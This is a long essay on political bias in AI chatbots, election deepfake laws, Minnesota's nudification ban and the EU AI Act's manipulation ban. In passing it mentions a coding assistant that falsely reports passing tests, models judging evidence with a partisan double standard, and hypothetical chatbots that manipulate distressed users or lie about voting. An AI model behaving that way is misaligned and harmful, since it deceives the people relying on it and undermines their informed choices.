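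Ratings like these measure readers' impressions, and a reader who thinks global warming is a hoax will see a slant in a true answer. This is less of a problem here because most of the 30 topics involved tradeoffs between values.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) define a neutral answer to a controversial question as one that people on both sides approve of as much, and as equally, as possible. They discard any answer if another has more approval from one side and no less from the other. From those that remain, they pick the answer with the smallest gap in approval between the two sides.

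In the study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 issues, with approval scored from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4's ordinary answers averaged 0.72 among people on the more liberal side of an issue and 0.60 among those on the more conservative side. The gap was smaller for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.70 and 0.64). Grok 4.1 had almost no gap (0.61 and 0.60), but mostly because neither side liked its answers much. The lean also varied by issue. On school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, most models' ordinary answers got higher approval from conservatives than from liberals.

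Stray and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 write one short paragraph for each side and end by acknowledging reasonable disagreement. Approval was 0.69 and 0.68 for the two sides. On average, people rated these answers less than 10% lower than answers that argued only for their own side, but on abortion, conservatives rated them 26% lower.

The same model, with the same safety training, leaned noticeably left by default but hardly at all when someone asked it for both sides. A model can therefore be harmless without leaning left, at least on questions of value.

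Equal approval doesn't make an answer true, because an answer that repeated a falsehood both sides believed might score very well. Stray and colleagues deliberately kept to disputes about values, so they asked about carbon taxes rather than whether the climate is changing. Some readers also object to balance itself. One participant wrote that there are not two sides to consider on school vouchers.

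### How the companies test themselves

Anthropic's test uses pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposite sides, such as one essay supporting Democratic health policy and another supporting Republican health policy. A model does well if it answers both with similar depth, effort and evidence. Across 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, the scores for even-handedness were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

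Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, which looks like a conflict of interest because Anthropic designed the test and did well on it. When the company checked a sample with GPT-5 as the grader, the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. Anthropic's models also had an advantage because the company ran them with a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt. Automated grading also missed some failures. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but never did what the user had asked.

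Rewarding equal evidence has a deeper problem. If one user asks what research supports a sound claim and another asks what research supports its opposite, honest answers should be unequal. On such pairs, a model could raise its score by padding the weaker case.

OpenAI tests for something closer to tone and coverage. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics, each worded in five ways from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model grades the answers for five faults, such as dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, or presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Charged liberal questions led to more biased answers than charged conservative ones did. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding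 that conservative askers moved the answers most, because they measured how far an answer moved, while OpenAI scored how one-sided it was.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show any sign of political bias. But most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 10% of the political ones. OpenAI also excluded answers that depend on a web search, so its test would not detect bias in how ChatGPT chooses sources.

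### A 2026 test and its replication

In June 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026) reported on a Washington Post test of chatbots' political bias. ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides, according to *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026). The LessWrong post repeats the test on two of the models, then removes the test's unusual conditions one at a time. The table gives the share of answers that presented only the left-leaning argument.

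| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's published result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Without the limit of 30 words | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Without any of the Post's writing instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| Also without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

A 30-word answer leaves little room to present a second side. A question counted as "fringe" if fewer than 30% of Democrats gave the supposedly left-wing answer, or fewer than 30% of Republicans gave the supposedly right-wing one. In one such question, the Post asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, and treated "yes" as the conservative answer.

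A model could mention both sides in every answer and still always recommend the left's policy, so the post's author also scored each answer's overall leaning. By that measure, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers were at least somewhat left of center, though only 10.5% of all its answers were solidly left. For Claude Opus 4.8, 81.1% of the answers were balanced and 15.8% were center-left. Language models did most of this scoring too, and the author checked samples by hand.

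These numbers fit the weak claim much better than the strong one. Both companies train for harmlessness and honesty, yet one model leaned far less than the other. The post also includes a guess about where some of the lean comes from. Online, the racist abuse that developers train models to avoid often appears next to praise for Trump and links to ordinary Republican websites, so a model may learn to avoid ordinary conservative positions too. Nobody has shown this yet, but if it is right, part of the lean comes from imprecise training rather than from the aim of avoiding harm.

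Except for some of the questionnaires, all of these tests used American political standards. Before Sweden's 2026 election, researchers had six models write just over 148,000 texts on 107 Swedish issues and compared the results with the parties' positions. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most of the models usually landed near the middle of Swedish politics and favored no party. Grok was the exception, especially on migration, crime and gender. A model that gives the same answers in both countries can be center-left in the United States and centrist in Sweden, where public health insurance is not a left-wing cause.

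When people ask models about elections, overconfidence may be a bigger problem than political lean. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how models relay parties' positions and found only limited differences in how they treated each party. The models did worse at handling uncertainty, often answering confidently when the documents they were given were vague or contradictory.

### A question of fact and a question of value

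Trump's order demands both truth-seeking and neutrality from models the government buys, and does not explain what to do when they conflict. Rozado and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who is known for his research on forecasting, want to measure the two separately. Their project, described in Manifund's *An Integrative Framework for Auditing Political Preferences and Truth-Seeking in AI Systems*, distinguishes a model's viewpoint preference (VP), meaning how far it favors one side, from its epistemic integrity (EI), meaning how fairly and accurately it handles evidence. They combine the two in a formula:

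ideological bias = VP × (1 − EI)

Suppose a model's preference is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. If its integrity is 0.9, its bias is 0.06, because it favors one side mostly where the evidence does. If its integrity falls to 0.2, its bias rises to 0.48.

The evidence strongly supports the claim that humans have caused most of the warming since 1950. A model that says so will please Democrats more than Republicans, which shows up as a preference, but the formula rightly allows this if the model follows the evidence whichever side it supports. To check whether it does, a researcher can run what Rozado and Tetlock call a turnabout test, showing the model two studies with the same design and opposite conclusions and asking how good the methods are. If the model finds fault only with the skeptical study, it has reached the right answer partly for a bad reason.

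The question "Should the United States adopt a carbon tax?" is only partly factual. Evidence can help estimate how much emissions would fall and what the tax would cost a family that drives to work. But someone who knew all of that would still have to decide how much today's drivers should pay for the sake of people who aren't born yet. Suppose a model with perfect integrity always recommends the tax. The formula gives it a bias of 0.6 × 0, or zero, even though the model nudges every user toward one side of a choice that evidence can't settle. So the formula works for the question about warming but not for the one about the tax, where Stray and colleagues' measure of approval is more useful.

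By 2026 Rozado and Tetlock had run turnabout tests on 30 models. In one set, the models judged mostly nonpolitical work, such as proofs, computer code and CVs, attributed to a left-leaning or right-leaning person. They slightly favored the left-leaning person, and more capable models did so less. In the other set, they judged evidence with a political framing, such as research designs and data on policy outcomes. The lean to the left was larger in this set, and more capable models showed no less of it. Telling the models to be rigorous or to ignore political cues reduced the lean but didn't eliminate it.

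This is a more serious criticism of developers than any quiz score. It also weakens Hagendorff's claim that the lean results from honesty, because a model that holds two equally good studies to different standards is not fully honest. Rozado and Tetlock have not yet given the same tests to people, who may well do worse.

### Approximate neutrality and the simulated citizens' assembly

Fisher and colleagues argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) that no model can be fully neutral. They say a model has to choose some position on every political topic, and declining to answer can also help one side. The training data and the people who rate a model's answers bring their own biases. This argument goes further than the digital-rights groups' point that a regulator has no unaltered model to restore.

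They advise approximating neutrality and propose eight ways to do it. For example, a model can refuse a question, avoid taking a stance, set out several reasonable views, or disclose its slant. A developer can also apply standards to the system as a whole, or the public can rely on models with different leanings. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarizes their test of nine models on 7,314 political questions. Refusing was perfectly safe but not very useful. Setting out several views was fair, though it could overwhelm the reader.

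The argument is persuasive about perfect neutrality, but it doesn't establish the strong claim. No judge is perfectly impartial either, and people can still tell a careful judge from one who rules for friends. The argument does create a problem for neutrality mandates, because if variety among chatbots is one way to achieve neutrality, a state that made every chatbot equally balanced would rule it out.

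Someone still has to decide what a model should approximate. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried leaving that decision to a simulated citizens' assembly. They first measured models' preferences by repeatedly asking which of two outcomes a model preferred, and found the choices consistent enough to summarize as a score for each outcome. They then had a language model play the assembly's members, with backgrounds drawn from US census data, and trained a model to share the assembly's preferences. The trained model's political bias fell, including in scenarios outside the training data.

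No citizens took part, though. The researchers decided that the model should match an assembly, that the assembly should be American, and that a language model could simulate its members. If the simulated conservatives were caricatures, the training would have copied the caricatures. The experiment is good evidence that developers can deliberately change a model's political preferences, but it doesn't show what those preferences should be.

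A law requiring every developer to adopt such an assembly's views would conflict with *Moody*, because the legislature would be correcting the balance of private speech.

### Which aims survive the objection

One way to test whether an aim of alignment has a political lean is to swap the parties and see whether it still makes sense to the same people. Following instructions passes this test, because a model that drafts equally good stump speeches for a Republican and a Democrat when asked serves both. Anthropic lets business customers set Claude up to reflect their own perspectives, so an advocacy group can have a partisan chatbot that fully follows its instructions.

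A narrow duty not to deceive the user also has no political lean. If a coding assistant reports that the tests passed when it never ran them, the user's politics make no difference. A broad duty to tell the truth is harder to keep neutral. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found that truth is the trait people most often request, but that they mean different things by it. Some want to hear from all sides and decide for themselves, while others want whatever science or fact-checkers have established, so the two groups would want different answers about vaccines.

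Accepting correction means that a model lets its developer stop, change or retrain it. This, too, works the same whichever party the developer prefers, but it doesn't determine who makes the corrections. Chinese developers depend on the same property when they train a model to refuse questions about the government, so a law that requires models to accept correction should not also let officials dictate the corrections.

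Harm, stereotype and balance are harder to define without taking a political position. If a user asks for the best argument against letting transgender girls compete in girls' sports, a guideline could class the request as hateful or as ordinary debate, and either choice takes a position. On stereotypes, people of any politics can see the error when a model scores identical résumés differently because of the name, but whether a joke about Texans or vegans demeans anyone is a matter of taste and politics. For balance, *NewsBench* (2026), a test of AI answers about the news, relies on detailed editorial rules written by experts, and its developers don't claim that their definition of neutrality is the only one or the best.

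Companies can't avoid these choices, but a state can avoid them by requiring only that developers keep a working off switch. Evidence that models with off switches lean slightly left would not by itself make that law legally vulnerable. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), which concerned buffer zones around abortion clinics, the Supreme Court said that a neutral law does not become content-based just because it burdens one side's speech more, although it struck the zones down for restricting too much speech. A law that requires "harmless" answers and lets an official decide which political arguments do harm is much harder to defend.

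## Laws against AI-made election falsehoods and fake images

On September 17, 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Assembly Bills 2839 and 2655, which let officials, candidates and voters sue over faked political videos. Seven weeks earlier, he had said that a video mocking Kamala Harris "should be illegal." California cannot now enforce either law against the people and companies that challenged it in court, but the legal reasons are different for each law.

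### A parody video and two laws

Christopher Kohls, a right-wing commentator who posts as "Mr Reagan," published the video on July 26, 2024. In it, an AI imitation of Harris's voice calls her a "deep state puppet" and "the ultimate diversity hire." Kohls put the word "parody" in the title. Elon Musk reposted the video that day without saying it was a parody, and it drew more than 100 million views. Kohls sued California minutes after Newsom signed the laws, according to his lawyers' account in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta*.

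Both laws covered "materially deceptive" media, meaning digitally made or altered sound or pictures that a reasonable person would wrongly take for an authentic record. A fake broke the rules if it showed a candidate and was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, or if it showed an election official and was likely to undermine confidence in the result.

| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
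|---|---|---|
| Who had to comply | Anyone distributing the fake, including people who reposted it | Platforms with at least a million California users |
| Main duty | Do not distribute it | Remove reported fakes within 72 hours, or label them in some cases |
| Who could sue | The government or anyone who received the fake | Candidates, elected and election officials, and government lawyers |
| Satire | Allowed with a prescribed label | Exempt, but the law did not define it |

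### Two rulings on different grounds

John Mendez, a federal judge in Sacramento, blocked most of AB 2839 on October 2, 2024, while the case went on. He called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel," the Associated Press (2024) reported. California did not appeal.

On August 5, 2025, he ruled against AB 2655 on the basis of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, not the First Amendment. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, generally protects online platforms from liability as the publishers of what their users post. Whether to take down or label a post is a publisher's decision, so a state cannot penalize a platform for deciding wrongly. Legislators had anticipated this problem. According to Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), an early version of the bill included a commitment to leave Section 230 alone,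 which legislators deleted a month later.

The injunction protects only X and the video site Rumble, but California agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any other online service that Section 230 covers. The agreement ends if the appeals court throws out the ruling.

The ruling against AB 2655 doesn't show whether the law favored an opinion, because Section 230 could also block an evenhanded takedown law. Congress could undo the ruling by amending Section 230, which would not be possible if the ruling rested on the First Amendment.

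On August 29, 2025, Mendez ruled on First Amendment grounds and permanently barred California from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls, the satire site The Babylon Bee and the lawyer Kelly Chang Rickert. California appealed the AB 2655 decision in September but, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, did not appeal the AB 2839 ruling. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reported that X and the other challengers filed their appeal briefs in March 2026. The appeal still appears to be pending. Even if California wins on Section 230, it will have to defend AB 2655 under the First Amendment, and its opponents say it has already conceded that strict scrutiny applies.

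### Why the speech law was too broad

In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Mendez accepted that California has a compelling interest in honest elections and that political deepfakes threaten that interest. He ruled against AB 2839 because the state had not used the least restrictive means of protecting it.

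California compared AB 2839 to the old rules against defamation and fraud, but only an injured person can sue under those rules. AB 2839 required only that injury be likely, and it let almost anyone who saw a fake sue. More than 240,000 accounts reposted Kohls's video, so a hostile campaign would have had many people it could sue. A judge would have decided what was deceptive, but rivals and officials could have started the case, and many people would delete a joke rather than pay a lawyer to defend it.

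Mendez also found viewpoint discrimination, because the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. This argument is weaker than his others. Defamation law also covers only damaging falsehoods, but it is not generally considered viewpoint discrimination. The law's text did not favor a party either, and Rickert said AB 2655 had kept her from posting AI images of police arresting Donald Trump.

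The clause about confidence in elections is a clearer example. It would have outlawed a fake that shows a county clerk admitting that her voting machines miscounted, but not one that shows her swearing that they have never made an error. Both fakes are false and concern a subject on which voters disagree.

The triggers were also vague. Mendez imagined a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders, which might lose the candidate some votes and win others. When he asked the state's lawyer whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video that started the dispute, the lawyer took no position.

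California replied that satirists could add a label, but the law's minimum text size meant the label would often have filled the entire screen. Mendez wrote that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke." That is persuasive for a label of that size but less so for labels in general, since Kohls had labeled the video himself. His label was outside the picture, however, so it did not survive Musk's repost. Requiring a small permanent mark would be more reasonable. Mendez still doubted that a smaller label would save this law, because satire would need one while some more harmful fakes would not.

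In January 2026 a federal judge in Hawaii struck down a similar law, also after a suit by The Babylon Bee. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the law's trigger, which included reckless disregard of the risk of "changing the voting behavior of voters," the purpose of nearly all political speech.

### Whether a reply can arrive in time

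Mendez preferred counterspeech (fact-checks, corrections and rebuttals) as the remedy. California's expert answered that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a government to counteract. The state cited a robocall, sent before the January 2024 New Hampshire primary, that imitated President Biden's voice and urged people not to vote. A correction is of little use if it reaches only half the audience, and only after the election.

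The challengers' expert cited Grok and Community Notes, X's system for users to write and rate corrections, as tools that already work at scale. Mendez sided with the challengers, mainly because strict scrutiny puts the burden of proof on the state. He did not find that corrections always catch up with falsehoods, and they probably don't.

California's laws also applied well before the last few days of a campaign. Kohls posted his video 102 days before the election, within the 120-day period in which AB 2655 required removal. That left more than three months to point out that Harris had never said those things.

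Scale also makes the state's own solution hard to carry out. Rumble's users upload about 12,000 hours of video a day, and its staff review content by hand. Under AB 2655, they would have had 36 hours to answer each complaint, in a state expecting at least 866 candidates in 2026. They would have had to determine whether the person shown was a candidate, whether the event had happened, and whether the clip was satire or would hurt anyone's electoral chances. The law penalized platforms for leaving up a forbidden fake but not for removing a legal one, so a busy reviewer would sensibly remove anything doubtful.

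The robocall also shows that a state may not need a deepfake law for the worst cases. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant behind it $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, a violation that did not depend on which candidate the call helped.

### Minnesota's older law, still in force

In 2023 Minnesota made it a crime to share a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the depicted person's consent, if the sharer knows or should know that it is fake and intends "to injure a candidate or influence the result." In 2024 legislators extended the ban to other periods, such as the weeks of absentee voting, and required state and local candidates who break the law to forfeit their nomination or office.

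Minnesota's law can cover flattering fakes as well as damaging ones, since both can influence a result, so it avoids some of the one-sidedness that Mendez criticized. In other respects it is at least as open to legal challenge as California's, because it applies to speech about elections, requires no actual harm, and carries criminal penalties.

No court has yet decided whether the law is constitutional. Kohls challenged it in September 2024 with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's copy of the video. In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Chief Judge Steven Colloton (2026) upheld a refusal to block the law while the case continues. He reasoned that Kohls had no standing to sue because the law did not cover a video labeled "parody," which a reasonable viewer would not take for a record of real events. Franson had standing because she had shared the video without the label, but she had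 voted for the law and waited more than 16 months to ask for an injunction.

Kohls's lawyers asked the full appeals court to reconsider in March 2026. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the statute's only test is how realistic a video is, with no exception for a label in the title. That is a fair reading of the text. Colloton's narrower reading helps satirists, but Minnesota's courts are free to interpret a state criminal law differently. The petition is the latest filing in the institute's list of case documents.

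X's challenge to Minnesota's law has not done better. In July 2025 a judge put its constitutional claims on hold until the Kohls appeal was over and let only its Section 230 claim proceed, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). Judge Laura Provinzino then denied X an early ruling in its favor on that claim because it had not shown that the law could harm it, as Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison* reported in December 2025. FindLaw explains that she thought X unlikely to spread deepfakes recklessly or try to sway an election itself. The law has survived because one challenger acted too late and two lacked standing, so these rulings don't show whether it would survive a challenge from someone charged under it.

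### Lies about when and how to vote

Mendez suggested that California could instead prohibit demonstrably false statements about the time, date, place or manner of voting. Suppose a campaign sets up a chatbot that tells supporters of the other party to vote on Wednesday, when the election is on Tuesday. An official can check the date without forming an opinion about either party, and the rule applies the same way whichever party runs the chatbot. A correction may also come too late, so the state has a better answer to the argument that counterspeech is enough.

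The best-known prosecution for this sort of lie was that of Douglass Mackey, who did not use AI. Before the 2016 election, he posted fake Hillary Clinton advertisements on Twitter, telling people they could vote by text message. A jury convicted him in 2023 under a Reconstruction-era law against conspiring to deprive people of their rights. In July 2025, a federal appeals court reversed the conviction in *United States v. Mackey* and ordered an acquittal.

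The court reversed Mackey's conviction because prosecutors had not proved a conspiracy. The statute punishes conspiracies, so they had to show that Mackey had agreed with others to interfere with people's right to vote. Other users had discussed such images in private message groups, but the government could not show that Mackey had seen those discussions or joined the plan. The court held that posting the images, even with bad intent, did not prove an agreement. It did not decide whether the First Amendment protects the images, and the trial court had earlier let the prosecution go ahead despite that defense. A legislature should ban the lie directly if it wants the law to cover people who act alone.

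A similar law in Minnesota has faced difficulties. Within 60 days of an election, it forbids people to spread information about voting that they know is materially false, with the intent to keep someone from voting. The Minnesota Voters Alliance says felons still under supervision after prison cannot legally vote, because it believes the state statute that allows them to vote violates the state constitution.

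In August 2026 a federal appeals court disagreed with a trial judge who had refused to block the law. Judge David Stras (2026), in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, reasoned that the state may not endorse one side of a legal argument and make it a crime to argue the other. That seems right, and a ban on lying about the election date could still stand, because nobody can honestly dispute the date.

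But Stras also wrote that false statements about voting have never been a traditional category of unprotected speech, and that Minnesota's law differs from a fraud law because it applies even if nobody acts on the lie. If so, even a ban on giving the wrong date may have to survive strict scrutiny. It could well survive, because the Supreme Court said in 2018 that states may prohibit messages "intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures." A legislature could make the ban easier to defend by requiring proof that a voter relied on the lie, but officials then could not act until someone had missed the election.

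### False statements about a named person

Defamation law gives candidates another remedy, but its requirements are demanding, as the first major American ruling on a chatbot's false accusation shows.

In 2023, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit brought by a gun-rights group. ChatGPT responded that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the group's money. Walters had nothing to do with that lawsuit. The journalist soon realized the accusation was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI (*Walters v. OpenAI*).

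A Georgia state court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, for several independent reasons. A reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact, because he had seen ChatGPT's warnings about its limits and had the real complaint at hand. Walters had not proved negligence, let alone the greater fault required in suits by public figures. He also conceded that he had suffered no actual damages.

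Chatbot developers can still be held liable after the ruling. A person who lost a job because an employer believed a chatbot's invented accusation would have a much stronger case on damages, and perhaps on whether the reader believed the accusation. The court's reasoning did not depend on the politics of the accusation, and OpenAI did not have to show that ChatGPT was accurate in general.

A politician suing over a deepfake could fairly easily prove the hardest element of a public figure's defamation case, because someone who fabricates a recording of a senator taking a bribe knows it is false. People who repost the fake are much harder to sue because they may believe it is real. Section 230 would usually protect the platform. Kohls would have a good defense because defamation law requires a statement that people could reasonably take as fact, and his video was an obvious joke to anyone who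 saw the label. Even if a candidate won, the verdict could come years after the election, too late to change the result.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

Minnesota's newest AI law, House File 1606, forbids the owner of a website, app or other software to let users "nudify" images of real people, meaning to add a realistic intimate body part that the original did not show. The harm it addresses has little to do with what anyone believes. The law has been in force since August 1, 2026, and the penalty is up to $500,000 per violation. According to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), 197 of the 198 legislators who voted supported the law.

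A law against fake nudes is probably content-based, because an official enforcing it has to look at the picture. But the official compares the picture with the original and does not judge whether it is fair to anyone, good for democracy, or likely to change votes. A fake nude humiliates a Republican as much as a Democrat. It can humiliate someone even if every viewer knows it is fake, so a correction helps little. By contrast, a voter who learns that a campaign video is fake can disregard it.

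xAI sued on July 27. ABC News' *Musk's xAI sues Minn. over first-in-the-nation law banning 'nudification' technology* (2026) reports that the company does not contest the state's interest in stopping people from distributing fake nudes without consent. It objects that the law also covers images whose subjects agreed to them, or even made them. It says the definition of "intimate part" includes parts of the body that people routinely show in public. And it complains that a company has no defense if it tries in good faith to prevent misuse and a user gets around its safeguards.

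These are serious objections to the law's breadth. A company facing $500,000 for each failure might block all editing of beach photos, or leave the state. Minnesota could meet much of the criticism by adding an exception for consent and a defense for companies with reasonable safeguards, and a court applying strict scrutiny would ask why it had not. The state responds that xAI is challenging the whole law before anyone has enforced it, so under *Moody* the company must show that the law's unconstitutional applications outweigh its legitimate ones. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office says xAI has fallen far short of showing this.

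xAI's objections are not about viewpoint, however. Nudity can carry a political message, as when the cartoon *South Park* broadcast a realistic fake of President Trump walking naked through a desert in July 2025. A tool that let a user make something similar could cost its owner $500,000, which is a real burden on satire. But a naked Democrat would cost the same.

In a brief filed on August 18, the Justice Department took no position on the injunction, though headlines described it as backing xAI, according to Constantin (2026) in *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*. The department argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. The main federal statute, the Take It Down Act of 2025, punishes people who publish fake nude images and requires platforms to remove them on request. Minnesota's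 law instead makes the toolmaker responsible for letting users create them.

Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the ban on July 31 and again on September 4. His main reason was that xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed, then asked for emergency relief three days before it took effect. He also found no irreparable harm and thought the public interest strongly favored the state. According to AI Challenge Watch's lawsuit tracker page, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim. xAI appealed the second ruling the same day, and the tracker lists no decision on the appeal. Minnesota can enforce the ban in the meantime.

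## Europe's ban on manipulative AI and the experiments on persuasion

A chatbot can talk someone into a harmful decision without using deepfakes. Since February 2, 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned some influence of this kind. A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, the largest fine in the act. Political campaigns also try to change people's decisions, so the ban has to distinguish manipulation from persuasion.

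### The four conditions of the ban

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain the ban in the most detail. The Commission adopted them two days after the ban took effect, and they are not binding (Radel-Cormann, 2025, *Prohibited AI practices*). They divide the ban into four conditions, and a system is illegal only if it meets all of them.

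For the ban to apply, first, someone must sell, launch or use the AI system. Second, the system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Flashing an image too briefly for the viewer to notice is subliminal. Building a message around a person's psychological weaknesses can be manipulative, and imitating a relative's voice is deceptive. Third, the technique must materially distort people's behavior by substantially reducing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Fourth, that decision must cause someone significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

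The ban can apply even if nobody intended the distortion. A model can learn to manipulate from its training data, or from training that rewards whatever human raters approve of. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that amendments to the Commission's original proposal added manipulative and deceptive techniques to the subliminal ones, and unintended effects to the intended ones. But the Commission says regulators should interpret the ban narrowly because the fines are so high.

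### A chatbot that sells to people in distress

Suppose a companion app infers from a user's late-night messages that she is desperate after a divorce. It waits for her worst evening, then tells her that people who don't get help right away rarely recover. She buys the €4,000 "healing program" that it offers for only ten minutes.

The technique is manipulative under the guidelines, which give the similar example of a system that secretly reads consumers' emotions and offers higher prices when they are most likely to buy. If the company has no basis for the claim about recovery, the technique is deceptive too. The warning and the deadline also left her little chance to think or compare prices. Regulators normally ask how an average member of the targeted group would react, but they may consider a particular person when the manipulation is personalized.

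The last condition, significant harm, depends on her circumstances. Losing €4,000 is probably significant if she is already in debt, while a €9 subscription that she can cancel is not. Replying that it never told the model to target divorced people would not help the company if it could have foreseen the problem and did nothing to prevent it. Even if the harm is too small for the AI Act, EU consumer law may cover the sale because it does not require significant harm.

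A regulator would have to read the conversation to decide this case, but the politics of the user, the company and the regulator would not affect the outcome.

### A chatbot that argues for a party

Suppose a political party puts a chatbot, clearly labeled as the party's own, on its website. The chatbot argues for lower taxes and answers objections. An undecided voter talks with it for ten minutes and then votes for the party.

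The Commission would normally call this lawful persuasion, which it says is open about its aims, offers relevant and accurate information, and leaves people free to weigh it. Such persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason.

The word "accurate" could cause trouble, though. If the chatbot says the tax cut will pay for itself and most economists disagree, a regulator might call the claim misleading and therefore a deceptive technique. The Commission generally excuses accidental falsehoods if the provider has warned users and added safeguards. But that excuse depends partly on keeping the system out of sensitive contexts, and the Commission names elections as one.

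The party's main protection is the requirement of harm, which the guidelines list as physical, psychological, financial and economic. To fine the party, a regulator would have to argue that voting for it had seriously hurt someone, perhaps because lower taxes mean fewer public services. That is a political judgment, and none of the Commission's examples resembles it.

The guidelines weaken this protection by adding that "broader societal harms" may compound the listed ones, and a footnote mentions democracy. Denemark (2025) calls the notion of significant harm ambiguous in *Regulating the Unseen*, a study of the ban's use against disinformation. If a regulator treated damage to democracy as a harm in itself, almost any effective but misleading campaign could meet the ban's harm requirement. The safer reading is that societal harm can only add to harm that identifiable people suffer.

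A narrow reading might also let the worst kind of political manipulation escape the ban. Suppose the chatbot poses as a neighbor and tells supporters of a rival party that police are making arrests at their polling station. The technique is plainly deceptive and keeps people from voting, but losing a vote is not clearly a physical, psychological or financial harm. Other EU rules cover part of the gap. A campaign needs people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them with online political ads. The AI Act also classes systems intended to influence voting as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management, though lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone those duties until December 2027.

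The 2026 amendments also added to Article 5 a ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material, but left the clause on manipulation unchanged. No regulator appears to have announced a fine under that clause by early December 2026, so there is no record yet to check for political favoritism.

### A broader definition for the most capable models

The EU also asks the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage "systemic" risks. They can show compliance by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its drafters said on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duties since August 2026.

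According to CSET, a technology-policy center at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and "harmful manipulation." The code describes the last as the strategic distortion of people's behavior or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalized targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It emphasizes long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes can include harm to democratic processes.

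This wording comes much closer to covering ordinary politics than Article 5 does. It covers beliefs as well as behavior, lists persuasion alongside deception, and does not require significant harm to anyone in particular. A model that was very good at making an honest case for a political party could arguably fall under it, and excluding such a model would depend mostly on the word "distortion".

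The consequence is milder, however. Under Article 5, an official decides whether a particular system broke the law, while under the code, a developer measures how well its model could manipulate people and limits the risk. The developer can do both without favoring a party, for instance by testing the model on arguments from the left and the right and applying the same safeguards to both. The danger is in the choice of scenarios. If every scenario involved a populist party winning votes, developers would learn which kind of persuasion worries officials. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the companies' taskforce has discussed the choice of scenarios with the Commission. xAI, which is fighting Colorado over compelled speech, signed the code's safety chapter and declined the rest.

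### How far a conversation moves people

Two papers published in December 2025 measured how persuasive chatbots are. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared the results with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

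Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Techniques with a more sinister reputation had less effect. Tailoring the argument to the individual never added more than a point, and appealing to the person's moral values worked worse than the basic instruction.

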